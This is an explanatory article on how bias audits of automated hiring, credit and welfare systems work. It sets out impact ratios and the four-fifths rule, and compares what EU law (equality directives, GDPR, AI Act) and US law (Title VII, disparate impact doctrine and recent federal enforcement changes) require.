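# Algorithmic bias audits in the EU and the US, and the problem of verifying bias in deployed systems

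## What is a bias audit of an algorithm?

A bias audit tests whether an algorithm's results differ between protected groups, meaning groups of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. The algorithms are automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people for a decision such as a job offer, a loan or a welfare check. An auditor, usually someone other than the system's user, collects the system's outputs for many people, sorts those people by group, and compares how often each group gets the favourable result.

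In 1978, US agencies settled on a standard way of comparing hiring rates between groups, and an EU directive of 2000 allows for statistics as evidence of discrimination. Lawmakers have since begun to write such tests into rules about algorithms. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit, and the EU's AI Act sets broader duties for systems in hiring, credit and other fields. The calculation takes only a few divisions, but it is much harder to know whether the result describes the system actually making decisions about people.

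### One tool, from application to decision

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer uses a résumé screener. The software converts each résumé into data, such as job titles, years of experience and qualifications. A statistical model then uses these data to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the applicant would do in the job. The employer has chosen a cut-off of 60. Applicants who score 60 or more go to a recruiter with the label "recommended", and the rest get a rejection email. The recruiter reads only the recommended applications, interviews some of those candidates and decides who gets an offer.

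The company that developed the screener is its provider (in the US, more often "vendor" or "developer"). The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. One organisation can be both. Under the AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The auditor tests the system, and a regulator enforces the applicable rules. The regulator is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in New York City, and a market surveillance authority in each member state under the AI Act.

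This division of labour causes much of the difficulty in verifying bias. The provider holds the model and its training data, while the deployer holds the applicants' records and knows where it set the cut-off. The auditor may have only what one or the other hands over.

### How bias gets in

The model learns from training data, typically records of past applicants or employees, and it can learn bias from them. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) describes several ways this happens. The records may contain the prejudices of earlier decision makers, so that a model trained on a biased recruiter's choices reproduces the recruiter's bias. They may also reflect bias in society at large. Or the model may find a pattern that predicts well only because a group was excluded in the past. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital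 Age*, warns that tools whose data do not sufficiently reflect all workers can also exclude qualified people. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

A developer with accurate and complete records still has to choose what the model should predict. Records don't directly show who is a "good employee", so the developer has to pick a measurable stand-in, called the target variable, such as sales figures, supervisors' ratings or length of service. The slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) stress that the right choice is often not obvious. If women left a firm sooner because their managers treated them badly, a model that predicts length of service will give female applicants lower scores, even though the firm's records are correct.

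Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve the problem, because other information can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for the missing characteristic. A postcode can indicate race, and a gap in employment can indicate motherhood. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, argues that blocking protected information will rarely protect the groups concerned. Cofone also points to a paradox in the law: a developer must ignore the protected characteristic to avoid treating people differently, but take it into account to avoid unequal results. Developers cannot simply remove every proxy either, because many of the facts that make a prediction accurate also correlate with a protected characteristic. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees no obvious way to say how much correlation is too much, or how relevant a fact must be to justify using it despite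 the correlation.

The last way a disparity can arise is through the cut-off score, which lies outside the model. Two groups can have nearly the same share of members scoring above 40 but very different shares scoring above 80, so an employer that raises the cut-off can create a large disparity without any change to the software.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

An employer that tells its provider to deduct ten points from every woman's score intentionally treats applicants unequally. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and EU law treats it as a form of direct discrimination. Most of the routes above require no intent and produce unequal results from a rule that looks neutral. Both legal systems have a separate doctrine for such cases.

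Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The EU counterpart, indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not objectively justified.

Bias audits measure an algorithm's results. They can show that fewer women than men pass a screen, but not why someone built the screen that way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says that audits with black-box access reveal nothing about the developers' intentions. In these audits, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot examine the model, its training data or its records.

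### The arithmetic

In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of New York City's published audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues illustrate the basic quantities with an example. From a pool of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job, a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

- The **selection rate** is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome: 50/100 = 0.50 for men and 40/100 = 0.40 for women.
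- The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. For men, the most selected group here, it is 1 by definition.
- The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between the two selection rates: 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.
- The **four-fifths rule** is the US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the statistical finding that a group is selected at a substantially lower rate.

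The ratio for women in the example is exactly at the rule's threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

The ratio and the gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the same 200 people keep the same scores, and only the cut-off changes (the figures for 40 and 80 are invented for illustration):

| Cut-off | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | Gap |
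|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| 60 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 10 points |
| 80 | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.50 | 5 points |

The gap between men's and women's rates of advancing is the same at a cut-off of 40 as at 80, but at 80 a woman is half as likely as a man to advance. Reporting the tool's bias as a single number therefore requires choosing a cut-off and a measure. Neither the gap nor the ratio reflects whether the people who advanced were the qualified ones, which other definitions of fairness take into account.

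Ratios also multiply across the stages of a hiring process. If the recruiter then interviews 25 of the 50 men and 16 of the 40 women, the ratio at that stage is again 0.80. Over the whole process, 25 in 100 men and 16 in 100 women got an interview, a ratio of 0.64, which falls short of the four-fifths rule even though each stage meets it. This is one reason Gerchick and colleagues consider an audit of a single tool in isolation incomplete.

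### Why a ratio below 0.8 is not proof

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a federal text from the EEOC (1978) and other agencies. Under the rule, a group's selection rate that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded" by the agencies as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph allows for exceptions, since a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not.

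Small numbers are the most common reason to discount a low ratio. If ten men and ten women apply, and five men and three women advance, the ratio is 0.60, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.80, and a difference of one person is weak evidence. Under the Guidelines, a larger difference may also not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of female or minority applicants atypical. An employer that makes a special effort to attract applicants from a group may get more unqualified applicants along with the qualified ones, which would lower the group's selection rate.

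A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out adverse impact either. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.84, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 800 people in groups that large. The Guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC has called the four-fifths test "merely a rule of thumb".

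A selection procedure with adverse impact can still be lawful if the employer can justify it. Under disparate impact law, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains, once the plaintiff shows that a particular procedure causes the disparity, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A lifting test for warehouse staff may have a low impact ratio for women and still be lawful if the job requires that much lifting. For Burrows, the question about any screening device, including a résumé scorer, is whether it measures what the job requires. Under the Guidelines, an employer with two justified procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact.

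European law has a similar structure but no 0.8 threshold. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers race and ethnic origin, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was no breach. The directive sets no ratio at which a disadvantage becomes "particular". A neutral rule that causes such a disadvantage is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary.

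The American rule of thumb may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, and the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that their repeal would take effect in January 2027. The statute and its disparate impact provisions would remain, and auditors could still calculate impact ratios, which do not depend on any agency's approval.

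### Audits, assessments and lawsuits

People use "audit" loosely for several procedures with different purposes. A bias audit compares a system's results across groups. An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation describes a system's purpose, its risks and how it plans to reduce them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires one before high-risk processing of personal data begins. An impact assessment can be thorough without including any selection rates.

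A conformity assessment is closer to product certification. Under the AI Act, it is used to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements on data, transparency, human oversight and other matters. High-risk systems are those in categories that carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. The provider, or in some cases an outside certifier, carries out the assessment before the system goes on the market and again after a substantial modification. A court case decides whether a particular defendant broke the law. A bias audit may serve as evidence, but only the court can weigh the defendant's justification and decide on liability.

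It also matters who does the audit and who pays for it. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation being audited, external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups. Internal auditors have the most access but an obvious interest in favourable results. The "independent" auditor under New York's law is external in this sense, so the audited organisation still pays for the audit. Gerchick and colleagues list the resulting concerns, including corporate capture of auditors and "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor chooses the data or model that gives the most favourable figures. Third parties have less reason to favour the organisation, but they usually have much less access. Cen and Alur therefore argue that auditors should have at least black-box access.

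They also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from an assumption and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. The starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If an auditor presumes that a tool is fair, whoever says otherwise bears the burden of proof, and weak data will leave the tool looking fair. If the auditor presumes that it is biased, the same weak data will count against the provider. The threshold for rejecting the assumption determines how often the audit will raise a false alarm or miss a real disparity. Someone has to make these choices before the test begins, and they are not purely technical.

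### What verification has to establish

Anyone relying on a bias audit first needs to know what the auditor measured. An employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers cannot rely on a ratio calculated at a cut-off score of 60. Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank people. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 New York audits and found that many relied on metrics that do not represent how employers use the tools.

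Audits also differ in the data they use. The data may come from the deployer's own applicants, from other employers' applicants or from "test data" assembled for the purpose. Many applicants never state their race or sex, and results that leave them out can be quite different from what they would be if their race and sex were known. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for these applicants, they found that tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule.

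Finally, the result has to hold for the system in use. An audit describes one version of a model, with one set of settings, tested on one set of people. Afterwards, the provider may retrain the model, the employer may advertise to a different audience, or a manager with too many applications may raise the cut-off from 60 to 80. With the scores in the table above, raising the cut-off alone would lower the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.50, while the published audit would still show 0.80.

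## What does European law require, and who checks?

European law still relies mostly on a test for unequal results that long predates its rules about algorithms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects that a résumé screener disadvantages her group has to rely on the equality directives and data protection law.

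### The equality directives

EU equality law protects different groups in different areas of life. The directive on race and ethnic origin, from 2000, covers employment, social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. A second directive from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Two main directives cover sex discrimination, one in goods and services (2004) and one in employment (2006). A bank can therefore face a claim under these directives if its credit model disadvantages women or Roma applicants, but older applicants have to rely on national law.

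All four directives define indirect discrimination in much the same way, and none sets a numerical threshold for it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a specific disparity in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, which a bias audit would report as an impact ratio of 0.89. The court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. But it added that a smaller disparity could also count if it persisted for a long time, and it left the assessment to the national court. Auditors in Europe can therefore calculate the same ratio as those in the US, but they have no legal threshold for telling a client which ratio is safe.

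A rejected applicant sees the rejection email but not other applicants' scores, and so will struggle to establish the facts that shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Meister* (2012) the court held that such an applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a national court may count the employer's silence against it. *Danfoss* (1989), a case about pay, is more helpful to claimants. It held that if a pay system is totally opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to an opaque scoring model, but the claimant would still need the average scores, and the directives do not require anyone to calculate them in advance.

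### What data protection law allows

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice has read "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores. A screener that automatically rejects everyone below the cut-off makes such decisions. The restriction does not apply if a recruiter genuinely reviews the low scorers before anyone rejects them. Otherwise, the employer may use the screener only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. The applicant can then generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. These rights protect individual applicants, but even a hundred successful complaints would not reveal whether the screener rejects women more often than men.

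Article 9 matters more for auditors. Unless an exception applies, it forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer with an ordinary legal basis can therefore compare selection rates for men and women, but it needs an exception to compare them by ethnic origin or disability. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse a prospective employer. Another exception allows the EU or a member state to authorise the processing by law for reasons of substantial public interest, as Article 4a of the AI Act now does.

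### The AI Act's duties on bias

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, scoring people's creditworthiness, and helping public bodies judge eligibility for benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, as a résumé scorer does.

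The main provision on bias concerns data. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so a provider that trained its screener on American careers would have to check whether Portuguese careers are similar before the screener is used in Portugal. The article gives special attention to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a screener learns from the hires it recommended.

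Article 10 does not mention selection rates or impact ratios. A provider almost has to calculate some similar measure to examine testing data for discrimination, but it chooses the measure and decides what response is "appropriate". It also cannot examine data it does not have, such as the results after an employer raises the cut-off.

The documentation rules come closer to a bias audit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions should also report, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. Annex IV requires the technical file to include the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, along with signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep this file for ten years and provide it to authorities, but need not publish it. The instructions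 for most systems go into a public EU database, so the public may be able to see some figures for specific groups.

Deployers have lighter duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a system at the workplace, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authority. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

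Nothing on this list requires a deployer to compare results between groups. This is a serious gap because the deployer is the one with the applicants' records. Deployers must keep the automatic system logs that they control for at least six months, so an auditor who arrives at the end of a year may find that logs from the first half have been deleted.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on deployers of systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is therefore exempt. The duty covers private companies that provide public services because services of a public nature, such as education, healthcare and housing, can also be provided privately,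 according to the Commission's *Recital 96* page.

The assessment has six parts: the process in which the deployer will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if those risks occur. A welfare office could complete all six without calculating selection rates. The deployer may also rely on an assessment the provider has already made, and since the Omnibus it can insert passages from its GDPR impact assessment. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

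After a system's release, Article 72, reproduced on the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* page, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. Much of that data would have to come from deployers, but the article only provides that they "may" supply it. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

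### Providers assess themselves

Who carries out the conformity assessment of an Annex III system depends on which of the annex's eight points covers it. Employment is in point 4, and credit and public benefits are in point 5. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 do the assessment themselves, through a procedure called internal control, without a notified body (the Act's term for an outside certifier).

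Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* page lists the steps a provider follows. The provider verifies that its own quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks its design and development process against that documentation, and then signs a declaration of conformity.

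The AI Act therefore does not require an independent bias audit of a résumé screener, a credit scorer or a benefits system. New York City's law is far narrower, but it requires employers to use an outside auditor. One practical argument for the European choice is that few organisations are yet equipped to certify such systems. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. As of the July 2026 amendments, only the biometric systems in point 1 could need a notified body, and even their providers may choose to assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant European standards.

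A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, but if it continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial. A screener that retrains itself every month, as described in its documentation, can therefore keep changing without a new assessment.

### What authorities may see and test

Market surveillance authorities provide the outside check. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they have full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if testing based on the provider's data and documents has been exhausted or has proved insufficient. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial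 supervisor. A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

This is much more than black-box access, but the data are those the provider used for development. To learn how real applicants fared, an authority must go to the employer and use the general inspection powers of EU product law, which the Act extends to deployers.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights have a separate way to obtain information. Under the original version of the law, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows, they could request any documentation kept under the Act about a high-risk system in Annex III and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they send their request to that authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if it does not already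 have it. The new wording also covers "any information", not just documentation. The European Parliament and Council made clear that equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, but those without such a power now depend on how quickly another agency works.

If the documents are not enough to determine whether an infringement occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for a technical test of the system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. This is the Act's closest provision to an independent bias audit, but the tests are not scheduled and happen only if someone first suspects a problem.

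The Omnibus also gave part of the supervision to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. With some exceptions, including banks, the office alone supervises a system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise most deployers, as well as a start-up's screener that runs on another company's language model. The AI Office may order a company to open its system to inspection and to retain data, and it may appoint its own independent auditors.

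### The postponement

National authorities cannot yet use these powers to enforce the rules on bias, because those rules have not taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the proposal would have started the rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this moving date and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

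The dates alone give a misleading picture, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Résumé screener first sold in the EU in 2028 | From the start |
| Résumé screener first sold in the EU before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Benefits system that a public authority already uses | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
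| New medical device with a high-risk AI component | From 2 August 2028 |

The second row matters most for systems already in use. The exemption applies to a type and model, so after one lawful sale before the deadline, the provider can still sell the same screener to new employers in 2029 without meeting Article 10. The Act does not define a significant change in design, and it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count. The rule also gives providers a reason not to fix old systems. A provider that redesigns a screener to remove a disparity may become subject to the full set of duties, while a competitor that leaves its product unchanged stays exempt.

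The official reasons for the delay, given in the Omnibus's recitals, are that the technical standards were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without a sound basis for compliance. This is a fair description, at least for bias, since no European standard on it was ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nevertheless calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo believes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and objects that the EU postponed the requirements without correcting this. Someone worried about discrimination could object for the opposite reason. The delay for Annex III systems is sixteen months, and any screener that reaches the market during that time can remain exempt after the delay ends.

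### Article 4a, step by step

One part of the Omnibus, Article 4a, already applies. It permits processing special categories of data to detect and correct bias. An employer might need such data to find out whether its résumé screener disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin.

The article must first apply to the employer. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. The Omnibus's recitals justify the extension on the grounds that a deployer's own actions can cause bias and that bias can arise outside the high-risk list, for example in tools that score applications for permits. The employer qualifies as a deployer, but an independent researcher, a journalist or a trade union investigating the same screener would not.

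The processing must also be strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission had proposed plain "necessity", but Cuatrecasas notes that Parliament and the Council both raised the threshold. The employer has to show that it could not detect or correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It has a good argument when auditing actual results, because testing the model on invented applicants shows how it scores a résumé but not whom the employer rejected last year.

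The employer must then meet several safeguards:

- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It restricts access to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality, and documents that access.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them gain access in any other way.
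- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Read literally, the third safeguard bars an employer from sharing raw records with an outside auditor, yet people trust an auditor's figures partly because the auditor calculated them from those records. An auditor who processes data on the employer's behalf might be exempt, because the GDPR does not count such an auditor as a third party, but Article 4a uses the term "other parties" without explaining whether it means the same thing. An auditor who works entirely under the employer's instructions is also less independent. The deletion rule causes a smaller problem, because nobody can repeat the calculation once the data are gone.

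Even with permission to process data on ethnic origin, an employer that has never asked applicants about it must start asking or infer it from other information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so the employer is free to do neither. A cautious employer might prefer not to look, because a calculated impact ratio of, say, 0.60 could shift the burden of proof in a discrimination case.

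### A European standard for bias

Article 10 leaves the choice of measure open, so much depends on a technical standard. The European standards organisations write such standards at the Commission's request. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

The standard on bias is not yet finished. Napolitano reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026) that the first AI Act standard, on quality management, was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. In the same month, the standards organisations opened the draft on bias, prEN 18283, for public comment. The German standards institute, DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026 in its entry for the project, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

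DIN describes a document with concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. At present, each provider can choose the measure that suits it. If the final version prescribes particular measures, an authority could check a provider's figures against a common method and compare them with other providers' figures.

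According to DIN's description, the standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording makes the companies' own specification a reference point for what counts as bias, whereas a court hearing a discrimination case would not start from what the employer wanted. A provider that never specified similar selection rates for men and women could argue that a difference in those rates is not unwanted. However, "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the text may still change after the comments.

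Napolitano objects more broadly that the Act sets the goal while the standards determine what compliance means in practice, and that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies, raises similar doubts about feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. It adds that existing international documents on bias are only technical specifications or recommendations. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission to make the development of the standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a good standard would have limited legal effect, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act. An employer whose provider followed the standard fully could still lose a case under the equality directives.

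### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act does require independent audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for one at least once a year. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive, qualified or negative opinion, and the platform must publish the report but may remove confidential information.

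These audits assess compliance with the Digital Services Act, including a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to the right to non-discrimination. An auditor may therefore examine whether a social network considered that its algorithm could show some job advertisements mainly to men, but need not calculate how many women saw them.

Both laws apply when a platform contains a high-risk system, such as one that targets job advertisements. Scrutiny of that system under the AI Act starts with the platform's existing risk assessments and audits, and the AI Office can investigate further. This arrangement does not cover a résumé screener that an employer buys from an ordinary software company, even if the screener rejects a large number of applicants.

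## What does American law require, and who enforces it?

No US federal statute requires employers or banks to audit their algorithms for bias. But for about fifty years, companies had a good reason to test their tools, because a federal agency or a rejected applicant could make them justify unequal results in court. Since April 2025, the agencies have stopped bringing such cases. Title VII still requires employers to justify unequal results, so job applicants can still sue, and several states have similar rules.

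### From *Griggs* to the 1991 amendment

Title VII took effect in July 1965. On the same day Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, introduced a written test for its better jobs, which it had previously reserved for white workers. It also required a high-school diploma. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school but only 12% of Black men had. An auditor today would report that gap as an impact ratio of 0.35. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against the company because both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and neither had a significant connection to doing the job well. The Court held that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

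After *Griggs*, employers were unsure how to prove that a test relates to a job. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 set detailed rules for validation, which means gathering evidence that a procedure measures what the job requires. An employer can show that scores correlate with later performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait on which the work depends. The Guidelines also call for employers to record each procedure's impact by race, sex and ethnic group, and to check for adverse impact at least once a year. This is the closest federal employment law comes to a routine bias audit. If an employer has no such records and employs few members of a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

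In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. The workers had shown that an Alaskan salmon company's cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and its other jobs mostly to white ones. The Court held that they also had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity and persuade a judge that the practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the requirement to identify a practice but shifted the burden of proving business justification to employers. The Act also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time.

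### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Suppose a rejected applicant sues over the résumé screener with a cut-off of 60. She must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, so it is not enough to point out that the firm employs few women. A screener may combine hundreds of variables, and nobody may know which of them lowers women's scores. Under the statute, if she shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be analyzed separately, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer cannot defend the screener by showing that it hired enough women in the end, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory stage.

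The employer must then show that the screener is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. It might compare the scores of the people it hired with the ratings their supervisors gave them a year later. This comparison is difficult because the employer has no ratings for anyone the screener rejected.

Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. A software provider can easily train several versions of a model, and two may predict performance about equally well even though one has an impact ratio of 0.72 and the other 0.86 (invented figures). But the 1991 act also forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so the employer cannot close the gap by adding points to women's scores, and any alternative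 screener or cut-off must apply to everyone.

Other statutes have their own versions of the doctrine. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims for age discrimination at work in 2005 and for discrimination in housing, including mortgages, in 2015. For other kinds of credit, the main authority was a federal regulation, which proved much easier to change.

### A reason to test without an order to audit

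An employer facing these three steps would want to know its impact ratio before a plaintiff's expert calculated it. If the ratio was low, the employer could validate the tool or look for a better one while that was still cheap. A careful employer would also ask the provider for test results before buying, which gave providers a commercial reason to produce them. Banks had another reason to test their credit models, since supervisors could examine them for disparate impact.

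This pressure had limits. No rule specified who did the test or which version of the model they tested, and companies could keep the results private, often by commissioning the work through their lawyers and claiming legal privilege.

Acting on the results of a bias test could also be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. But the majority accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. Auditing a screener before using it is therefore safer than discarding its rankings after seeing who ranked highest.

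### The federal agencies withdraw

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability and gave agencies 90 days to review court judgments and settlements that relied on it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, objected that this pushed agencies to ask courts to lift orders the agencies had already won.

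The EEOC had largely stopped pursuing complaints of unintentional discrimination by the autumn of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) describes an internal memo in which the agency told staff to close, by 30 September 2025, almost all pending complaints based solely on such discrimination. Staff then had to send "right to sue" letters giving the workers 90 days to go to federal court. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency also cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, who would have been critical to any case about a hiring algorithm. One worker sued the EEOC in October 2025 for dropping its investigation of her complaint.

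In June 2026 the EEOC made this a multi-year policy in its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026). The agency will not start or continue any disparate impact lawsuit, and will keep the theory out of its investigations as far as possible. It gives limited resources as one reason and argues that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious. The plan also lists sharing employees' race or sex data with managers or the public among the practices that may encourage unlawful decisions. An employer who reads this might well hesitate to publish selection rates by race, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires, even though those rates mostly describe applicants rather than employees.

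Welfare claimants lost a different protection, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the executive order told the Attorney General to begin the same process for other agencies' regulations. Private individuals have been unable to sue under these regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. If the agencies do not act, no one can bring a Title VI disparate-impact case for a claimant who loses benefits because of a scoring rule that is neutral on its face but disadvantages some groups more than others.

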